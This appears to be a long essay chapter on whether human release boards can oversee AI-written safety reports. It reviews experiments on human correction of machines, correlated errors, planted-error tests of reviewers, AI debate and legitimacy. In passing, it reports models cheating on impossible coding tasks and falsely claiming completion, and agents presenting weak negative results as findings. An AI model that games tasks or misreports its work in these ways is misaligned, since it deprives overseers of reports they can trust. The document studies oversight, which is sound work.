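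### Giving people the power to correct a machine

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people correct a machine's worst mistakes when allowed to. They recruited 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants read short profiles of 20 American high-school students and predicted how well each had done in a national maths test. For help, they could choose estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Sele and Chugunova randomly assigned 108 people to submit the estimates unchanged and let the other 184 adjust them. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy.

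People who had to submit the estimates unchanged chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Those who could make adjustments chose it 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41). But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them by less. The model's estimates also led to slightly less accurate final predictions than other people's estimates did, though that difference could be due to chance.

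Participants therefore failed most often where a check would have been most useful. However, they read the same profile the model used and had no other relevant information, since few people in Switzerland know much about American maths scores. The experiment tested a second judge with the same information as the first, whereas the case for sign-off depends on the second judge having different information. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary on Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova say that results are likely to depend on the machine's reliability, the person's expertise, and whether that person can examine the inputs behind the recommendation. A board that reads only the report, and knows little beyond it, is in much the same position as the participants.

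### Michigan's fraud findings

The audit of Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, seems to offer better news, since the state reversed a smaller share of findings when a human investigator was involved. The state finished its review in August 2017. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency says that it reversed 85 per cent of 40,195 findings made by the computer alone and 44 per cent of 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator. The gap is 41 percentage points. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an error rate of 93 per cent without a human reviewer, but the state had then checked only some of the cases, about 22,000 according to the Associated Press (2017). Comparing that earlier figure with the final 44 per cent overstates the gap by 8 points.

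The number of errors the investigators caught can't be determined even from the final figures. The investigators didn't receive a random sample of cases, so the accusations they handled may have been stronger than the others from the start. The review also covered only people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared.

The published figures are consistent with investigators catching most of the wrong accusations or none of them. If the accusations that reached investigators were as bad as the others, with 85 out of every 100 wrong, investigators would have had to throw out about 73 of those 85, or 86 per cent, to bring the share of wrong accusations down to 44 per cent, even if they never cleared anyone who was guilty. But if only 44 in 100 were wrong when they arrived, investigators could have approved every one and produced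 the same figure.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim statement from May of that year, explains why the agency reversed 6,872 findings in which staff had taken part. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which could make it look as if the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. The agency reversed another 22.5 per cent based on information it had not obtained or received by the time of the original decision.

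An investigator who followed the agency's method could not have caught the wage error, however carefully she read, because the method was wrong. A release board could fail in the same way if company policy accepted a test that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Every member might apply the policy correctly and still approve a dangerous model. To prevent that, a member would have to question the policy, which would take knowledge or independence that the people who wrote it lacked.

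In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, and a later law required a person to verify each finding. That should prevent some errors, but the most common error came from averaging quarterly wages, and a person who verified findings the same way would have repeated it.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems did a task together and how well each did it alone. On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Together they did better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people.

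Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and overlaps very little with the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

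The gain of 0.53 comes from comparing people who have AI help with people who have none. The alternative to a release board is automatic release on the strength of the report, so the gain does not measure what the board adds. The 2024 finding about who performs better alone is more relevant. It suggests that if AI systems become better than people at judging a model's safety, an approver who tries to redo the AI's judgement will tend to make the result worse. An approver who does a different part of the job might still improve the result. In the 2026 data, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate subtasks, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this pattern does not establish cause and effect.

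Average performance is also the wrong measure of a safety check. If *p* is 2 per cent, 20 of every 1,000 models presented as safe are dangerous, and a company that releases all of them is right 98 per cent of the time. An approver who refuses half of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the safe ones stops ten dangerous models and 49 safe ones. She lets the other ten dangerous models through, so 59 of her 1,000 decisions are wrong and accuracy falls to 94.1 per cent. An experiment that counted only right and wrong answers would suggest that she did harm. Yet with the losses and benefits used above, she adds 510 units over the 1,000 models, because the loss from one missed danger equals the loss from ten false refusals.

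*AutoAnalysis* is AI-produced evidence. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, and they acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. The earlier, conventional analysis found the same pattern, which is a good reason to trust the direction of the result but a weaker reason to trust its exact size.

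### When the AI is deliberately wrong

Researchers can estimate an approver's detection and false refusal rates only if they know which of the machine's answers are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted the errors themselves. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants attempted reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

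In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when its answers were correct and 31.5 per cent when they were wrong. Those who consulted it rejected 20.2 per cent of its wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its correct ones. Access also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

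Payment and feedback helped people catch errors. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, about twice the comparison group's rate, and only 7.8 per cent of its correct ones.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave people a task closer to an approver's. They asked 208 online participants to review an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each one, participants could use the verdict or choose to "do more research". Two documents that the AI had relied on were available in the same window. Participants used 73.4 per cent of the correct verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the wrong ones, so they turned down nearly two-thirds of the errors.

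The table applies the formula to these results, with *p* = 2 per cent, *L* = 100 and *C* = 10 as before. It treats each rejected answer as a refusal.

| Experiment | Wrong answers rejected (*d*) | Correct answers rejected (*f*) | *d* / *f* | Gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 2.8 | −0.31 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 1.6 | −0.82 |
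| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 5.4 | +0.08 |
| Warren and colleagues | 64.3% | 26.6% | 2.4 | −1.32 |

In every row, people did better than chance, rejecting wrong answers more often than correct ones. Only the group with pay and feedback exceeded the required ratio of 4.9, and only narrowly. The fact-checkers caught the most errors but had the worst net result, because they also rejected more than a quarter of the correct verdicts. But that result depends heavily on how much is lost when a correct verdict is refused. "Do more research" is a milder response than withholding a model, and if it caused a little less than half the loss, the fact-checkers' net result would be positive. A board that can send a report back for another test therefore needs less skill to be useful than one that can only approve or refuse.

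These numbers don't apply directly to a release board. The participants were not specialists, and they spent only minutes on each question. They also saw wrong answers about half the time, while an approver in the example would see one misleading report in fifty and might well stop checking for errors. But a board can call in experts and question the people who ran the tests, which the participants could not do.

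Time pressure may matter too. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They rejected 27.7 per cent of the wrong answers and 32.6 per cent of the correct ones, so their rejections no longer helped identify wrong answers. But the difference between them and the participants without a time limit could be due to chance.

An approver also needs to be able to say that she doesn't know. Because a safety case has to convince the board, a board that can't decide should refuse. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. When participants were rewarded for accuracy, they consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but they suspended judgement only somewhat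 more often. If boards behave the same way, a fluent report could push undecided members towards approval.

People seem more likely to look at the underlying evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues found that 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas few people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. A written explanation made people less thorough. Among participants who saw only the verdict and the system's stated certainty, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who also got an explanation. The explanations did not make people measurably more likely to accept wrong verdicts, but a board member with a well-written summary may also be tempted to skip the chapters.

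Feedback is harder to provide because a board that refuses a model will usually never learn whether it was dangerous, and if it approves a dangerous one, the harm may take months to appear. Airlines faced a similar difficulty because automation seldom fails in flight. The Straits Times column describes how they train pilots in the ways it can fail and encourage them to fly by hand from time to time. A developer could give its approvers similar practice by having them judge a mix of sound reports and reports with planted errors, then telling them which errors they missed. The exercise would also produce estimates of *d* and *f* for the people who sign.

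## What approvers can still check when they cannot judge the evidence

Planted errors can test a release board only if somebody knows where they are, but AI-written safety research may also contain errors that nobody planted and no reader can find. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that such errors could lead a company to release a dangerous model even if no AI system tried to deceive anyone. If they are right, a board cannot protect the public just by reading the report more carefully, so its usefulness as a safety check depends on what else it can examine.

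### How honest research could mislead a board

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI agents doing the research are not scheming. They also set aside the possibility that the research simply fails, because the company would then know that it had no safe model to release. Their argument has five steps:

1. Before each release, a developer wants an overall safety assessment that is accurate and shows a low risk.
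2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents that learn from human ratings of such tasks will make mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss.
4. These mistakes will be harder to spot than the mistakes in human research.
5. Developers cannot safely wait for experience to expose them.

They conclude that a report could survive extensive human checking, strongly suggest that a model is safe, and be catastrophically wrong.

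The second step rests on a difference between alignment and most engineering, which is that nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as the model's score on an honesty test or the behaviour of a weaker model trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge what those results imply about the powerful model. A study based on an honesty test will be wrong if the test actually measures politeness. Even if every study is correct, combining them is another task that is hard to supervise.

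Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fourth step. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be ones people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Copies of one model share training data and weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can produce more research than anyone can read, and their arguments may eventually use concepts that no person can understand.

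In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) roughly estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. That is about 10,000 times what 1,000 people could read full-time. Most of this text would be working notes that a board doesn't need to see. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks out the few papers that matter, the board has to trust its choice.

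The evidence for the fourth step is mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of attempts. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check. Research by humans also contains errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in the mathematics.

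The fifth step is that such errors are more dangerous here than in other sciences. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments corrected them with little harm done. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the first clear sign may be a catastrophe. A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts this with work on making AI more capable, where developers can measure success by revenue and try again after a failure. Developers do learn from smaller safety failures, as Anthropic did when it found that its biological-weapons filters had been off for eleven months. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that are not preceded by smaller failures.

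### Ten favourable studies

Suppose the board's report contains ten studies of whether the model is dangerous. Before reading them, the board thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each study's result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous.

If the ten studies are independent and each favours safety by 3 to 1, the board can multiply the odds. The result is 59,049 to 1 in favour of safety, or about a 0.002 per cent chance of danger. But if all ten rest on one assumption, such as that the model cannot tell a test from real use, they may amount to one study repeated ten times. The odds would then still be 3 to 1, and the chance of danger would be 25 per cent.

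Even a modest suspicion that studies share an assumption can make their agreement much less reassuring. Suppose that half of 10,000 models are dangerous, and that a single study clears 75 per cent of safe models and 25 per cent of dangerous ones. For 1,000 of the models, all ten studies share an assumption and always give the same result, so they clear 375 safe models and 125 dangerous ones. For the other 9,000, the studies are independent, and all ten clear only about 253 safe models and almost no dangerous ones. Of the 753 models with ten favourable studies, 125 are dangerous, or 17 per cent. A board that began with a 10 per cent suspicion of a shared assumption should therefore become more suspicious when all ten studies agree. The effect is smaller if studies almost never fail a safe model. If each clears 99 per cent of safe models and 33 per cent of dangerous ones, about 3.5 per cent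 of the models with ten favourable studies are dangerous.

Researchers have measured how much AI systems' errors overlap when several of them judge the same material. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent votes:

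*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the same formula and found that 21 combinations of models and prompts counted as about 2.6 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges counted as 3.51. If the errors in the board's ten studies were as correlated as those ten judges' errors, the odds against danger would be roughly 47 to 1. The chance of danger would then be about 2 per cent, more than a thousand times the figure for independent studies. The judges were doing other kinds of work, so research agents' errors may be more or less correlated than theirs.

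Models from different developers are less correlated than models from the same developer, but they are not independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across model families, prompts and training runs.

Adding people to the panel may not solve the problem, because people also make the same mistakes as each other. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experienced practitioners predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows customers two versions of a product to see which works better. Their predictions were right 48.5 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

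A board member who cannot follow the studies can still ask which assumption, if false, would most weaken the report. Bowkis and colleagues mention a method from safety engineering, the Bayesian belief network, which maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. But they warn that some connections will be unknown and new ones can appear suddenly. For example, if the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it could not will fail at the same time.

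### Relying on experts

People sensibly rely on experts whose work they cannot judge. An airline passenger who knows nothing about turbine blades is still right to board the plane, because crashes are public, independent inspectors examine aircraft, and an airline that cuts corners can lose its licence. A developer could arrange independent inspection of AI-produced research, but it cannot safely build up the long public record of failures and corrections that makes flying trustworthy.

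In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. Similar evidence about an AI agent may be harder to get, so reviewers may have to rely more on the work itself.

Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that checking work can be easier than producing it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku, and a board member may spot a fatal flaw in an experiment she could never have designed. One such flaw may justify refusing, but to justify approval she needs good reason to think there are none, which is much harder to establish by reading.

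Some kinds of research are easier to check than others. Carlsmith expects people to evaluate experimental alignment research reasonably well, because they have a good record with ordinary science. He also points out that, at first, they would need to evaluate only work at the level of the best human researchers, which is easier than evaluating a superintelligence's. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as proposing new threats or overall strategies, because reviewers can often do little more than think and argue about it. He puts safety cases at least partly in this category. A board may therefore find the individual chapters of a report easier to check than the page-one conclusion it acts on.

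### Judging how the evidence was made

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who cannot tell whether a textbook on string theory is accurate can still find out who wrote it and how. People usually do some of both, and rely more on the process as the output becomes harder to judge.

| What the approver examines | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Whether it needs a human |
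|---|---|---|---|
| How the company trained and supervised its research agents | Rewards for pleasing reviewers; gaps in supervision | Faults that appear only in work nobody can check | Somebody has to judge whether good work on easy tasks predicts good work on hard ones |
| The agents' track record | Frequent mistakes on work that people can check | Mistakes on new kinds of work | Not to keep score |
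| The independence of evaluators | Mistakes that only some evaluators make | Mistakes that they all make | A person can be one of the evaluators |
| Thresholds set before the tests | Pass marks that moved after the results came in | A bad test or a bad pass mark | To choose the thresholds, but not to apply them |
| Records of every test run | Bad results missing from the report | Tests that nobody ran | Not to compare the records, but somebody must be able to demand them |
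| Planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Errors unlike the planted ones | Only if people are among the reviewers |
| AI-assisted review | Flaws that a reviewer would have missed alone | Flaws that the AI assistants miss too | AI judges sometimes do better than people |

An approver who evaluates the process knows that the agents did well on work people could check, and has to judge from this whether they also did well on work people could not check. *Automation collapse* sets a demanding standard for this judgement. It argues that people who hand safety research to an AI system must either understand afterwards what it did or have good reason to trust the whole system, including the parts that AI wrote.

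A track record helps only if it is long and relevant. A developer with a 26 per cent chance of disaster at each release would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing ten releases in a row without one. Ruling out a 1 per cent chance with the same confidence would take about 300 releases without a disaster. Research agents can complete hundreds of experiments quickly, but people can score only those whose answers they can check. Lermen expects reviewers to double-check less after a few rounds of good results.

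People may find it hard to stop judging outputs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing marks. This is a thorough way to check a few tests, but a board member cannot repeat months of experiments she does not understand.

Once a company has planned a release, a disappointing score can start to look acceptable. Recording the threshold in advance guards against this, because a program can then alert the board if the model misses it. But Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety cases into rigid standards, because the argument has to change with the system. They also describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision. A company could keep some flexibility by letting staff change a threshold if they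 show the board the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

Pass marks are of little use if the developer can choose which results to report. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model nine times in ten. If agents run ten independent versions of the test, the model has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least one, and a report that mentions only a pass would look sound. The board can find out about the other runs only from records that whoever wrote the report cannot edit, such as automatic logs of computer use. A program could compare those logs with the report, since the comparison requires no understanding of the science.

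### Planting errors to test reviewers

Planted errors can measure what share of errors AI reviewers catch, just as they can for a board. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors in total. The best reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so different systems found different errors.

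All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would have asked whether the researchers had left anything out, but none of the systems flagged the omission. A board therefore has good reason to obtain complete test records and not rely on a reviewer, human or AI, to notice what is missing from a report.

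The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. Some comments that did not match a planted error may have been right, because the original papers had flaws too. He also used an AI model to decide which comments matched planted errors and checked only some of its decisions by hand. A board that received 51 comments on every chapter would still have to work out which ones mattered.

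*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran a similar test with 177 errors in astrophysics papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a publicly available AI tool, found 40.7 per cent of them, but only 8.9 per cent of the citation errors. The best system found about 71 per cent. Two reviewers built on openly available models found less than 3 per cent, even in papers on machine learning, their own field. A board therefore learns very little from being told that an AI system reviewed a report, unless the board also knows how many planted errors that system catches, and of what kinds.

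Human experts are not obviously better than AI reviewers at finding errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human peer reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of planted errors, and training helped little. Those trials used different papers and errors from the tests of AI reviewers, so they do not show that AI reviewers are better. But a developer could compare the two on its own reports by giving its board and several AI reviewers the same mix of sound and flawed ones. It would need a large set, because a board that caught 14 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate from about 48 to 85 per cent.

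Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A developer can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that human reviewers do not recognise. They propose a harder test, in which one team instructs an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This test would probably better show how a board would cope with subtle errors, but it would still show little about errors that neither team could understand.

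### Reviewing with AI help

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to reach the right answer without knowing the subject.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 non-experts to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to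 70.1 per cent with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, with a single adviser.

A safety report written by one team of agents resembles the single adviser more than the debate. These results suggest that a board would do better if it also commissioned a second AI system to argue against release. Even with debate, though, Carro and colleagues' participants scored only 7.6 percentage points better than a coin toss. Groups did somewhat better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent under a weighted vote.

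AI judges were far more accurate than the people in the same study. GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 84.9 per cent of the time without debate and 90.4 per cent with it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent with debate, though that drop could be due to chance. The models may have known many of the answers from their training data, which would not help them judge new evidence about an unreleased model. Still, a company that adopts debate as a safety measure would need to test whether a human judge improves the result.

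Debate also lets persuasive writing sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. They found that changes such as added jargon, extra length or faulty reasoning shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

In most debate experiments, the AI has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, but an approver is more likely to face a system that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with an older model, GPT-4. In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions on which the model was known to be right 75 per cent of the time. Showing them arguments for both answers before they talked to the model helped when it was wrong, but gave no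 overall advantage. In another experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. A board that did its own background reading might be reassured in the same way.

People who already know the subject may benefit more from AI help. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, saw an AI system's scores and explanations, and rated the videos again. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73. No comparison group repeated the ratings without AI, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10, when the ratings treated as correct came from people who had not seen the AI's scores.

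None of these experiments asked anyone to combine ten related studies into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate offer no good way to do so. Debate breaks a claim into smaller parts, on the assumption that the judgements are easy to recombine. When the evidence is correlated, a judge could decide every part correctly and still estimate the risk at 0.002 per cent when the right estimate was 25 per cent.

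### When the original researchers judged the work

The approvers in these experiments knew much less than the AI systems they were judging. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried the opposite arrangement. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that human researchers had finished but not yet made public. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use per project and further computing for experiments. One of each paper's human authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

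Both rejected it. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their early ideas resembled the original authors'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave up on them too soon, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

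AI reviewers had already found many of the same flaws. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but it listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The human experts knew which flaws mattered most. A human approver who knows the subject well enough may be useful for picking the serious flaws out of a long list.

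The study does not show that a release board could do the same. The reviewers had spent months on the exact questions the agents were trying to answer, while a board would usually see the agents' answer without having worked out its own. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own methods. The study covered only two papers, both poor, so it cannot show how often such reviewers would reject good work.

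The papers were also bad in ways that experts could see. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre", and both complained about the writing. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. A misleading safety assessment of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues describe would be clearly written and appear well supported, so we can infer little from these rejections about whether reviewers would catch one.

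A developer could still use this method by asking a few human researchers to investigate one of the report's questions without seeing the agents' answer, and then to review the agents' chapter on it. If the developer chose the question at random and kept the choice secret, the agents could not take extra care over that chapter. The work might take months and would cover only a small part of the report. But if the researchers found a serious flaw, the board would have good reason to distrust the other chapters too, even if no board member could have found the flaw.

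## Whether a signature makes a decision legitimate

Even if the release board found every error in its 300-page report, people outside the company could still ask who gave five strangers the right to expose them to the remaining risk. Being good at finding errors doesn't give the board that right. Similarly, an elected council has the right to pass even a bad budget, and an outside accountant doesn't gain that right by writing a better one.

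A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it does. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher describes normative legitimacy as the property that public decision-making needs to exercise authority over people rightfully. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, writes about perceived legitimacy, the widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holder uses it justifiably. The public may distrust a board that has the right to decide, or accept one that doesn't. Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy.

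### Authority inside the company and outside it

Suppose the company's rules require four of the five board members to sign, and all five do. Shareholders elected the directors, the directors appointed the board, and the board followed its procedure, so the release is authorised under the company's rules. But if the model makes a biological attack easier, the victims may include people in other countries who have never used the company's products and had no say in the decision, either directly or through a representative.

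Democratic authority comes from institutions that the people affected can choose, instruct and remove. The two executives who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports have authority within the company, but their position does not give them democratic authority. The financial independence of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not give it a public mandate either.

Companies can copy the procedures of public institutions. Abiri's main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasons. He thinks such a body can make how a company uses its power less arbitrary, but can't justify the company having that power. A release board with outside members, published opinions and an appeals process would face the same objection.

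### The argument from authorisation

Someone who thinks a human signature gives a decision normative legitimacy could argue as follows:

1. A decision that exposes other people to serious risk needs an authorised decision-maker.
2. Only people, and institutions run by people, can hold that authority.
3. So a person or a human institution must make the decision.
4. When the board signs, a human institution has made the decision, so the decision is legitimate.

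People who care only about results, whom Danaher calls pure instrumentalists, would reject the first step. For them, a machine that released only safe models would be more legitimate than an authorised board that let dangerous ones through. Danaher objects that this view could justify treating witnesses cruelly if that produced more accurate evidence. He also rejects pure proceduralism, the view that only the procedure matters, because a respectful process can still lead to a terrible decision. He prefers a mixed view in which both results and procedure count. If he is right, risky decisions need proper authority, but a board that kept approving dangerous models would lose legitimacy however carefully it followed the rules.

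Danaher writes about public bodies that issue coercive rules, and releasing a model doesn't impose a rule on anyone. But the nurse can't opt out of the risk, so she has a similar claim to a justification.

The second step, that only people can hold authority, is hard to prove. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI system that performs every task flawlessly once somebody has set its goals. Yao argues that even this system would leave open which purposes should govern, whose interests should count and who must answer for the result. But Yao stipulates that the system has no authority over these matters, so the thought experiment doesn't show that an AI system could never have such authority. A more practical reason for accepting the second step is that no public has yet given an AI system the right to make such decisions, or worked out how to hold one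 to account.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because people can exercise their authority in advance by making a rule. A legislature could pass a law under which a computer calculates everyone's tax bill, and the bills would carry the legislature's authority even though no official had decided any of them. It could also authorise the automatic release of any model that passes ten listed tests. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that human decisions and those made by machine learning are less distinct than they seem, and that the dispute is better understood as being about when people take part than whether they do.

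Some laws nevertheless insist on a person at the end of the process. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq examines four possible justifications for such a right:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population;
- the person affected might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons;
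- a machine might fail to give reasoned, individual consideration;
- machine decisions might harm other people or society at large.

He concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision, and that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually address the underlying concerns better. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also finds that the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity. He argues that focusing on humans in the loop is no longer enough, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency.

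These conclusions carry less weight for a release board. Huq thinks machine decisions are feasible where there are many similar cases and enough past data to predict from, as with welfare claims or bail. A frontier developer makes only a few release decisions, each about a model unlike the last, and has no long record of catastrophes to learn from. A rule written in advance will probably miss something, which is a good reason to have people decide each case if they can notice what the rule missed. If the board can't judge the evidence, this reason justifies little more than having it choose how much risk to accept.

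The board's signature can't supply the public authorisation that the argument requires at the start, because the board has authority only within the company. The fourth step overlooks this by assuming that any human institution will do. A law could change this by setting the tests, letting a regulator inspect the company's work and giving outsiders a right of appeal. The board would then exercise a limited power given to it by the public. Without such a law, the argument supports having a human decision but doesn't justify leaving that decision to this board.

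### When the approver cannot give reasons

An authorised approver may still be unable to explain her decision. Danaher distinguishes this problem, opacity, from the more familiar worry that companies and governments collect and use data in secret. A safety report could be opaque even if the company published all of it. He argues that legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits their chances to do either. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy even if the algorithms make better decisions.

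Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's "chaotic storage" system, in which an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Workers understand that this saves room, but they need the algorithm to find anything. He doesn't think such a general understanding is enough for citizens when a system exercises power over them. They needn't follow every calculation, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision.

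Adding a human reviewer doesn't satisfy him. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer can't either. If only a few experts can, everyone else has to trust them, and rule by algorithm is replaced by what political philosophers call epistocracy, rule by those who know most.

A signature can hide how little the signer has checked a decision. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a plan for deciding unemployment claims in Nevada, in which an AI tool would read the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a ruling. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The plan aimed to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. In that time, a referee could read a draft but could hardly check it against a long transcript. She would also know that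 only disagreeing led to an investigation. The claimant would receive a ruling with reasons and a person's name on it, although that person might never have worked through the reasons.

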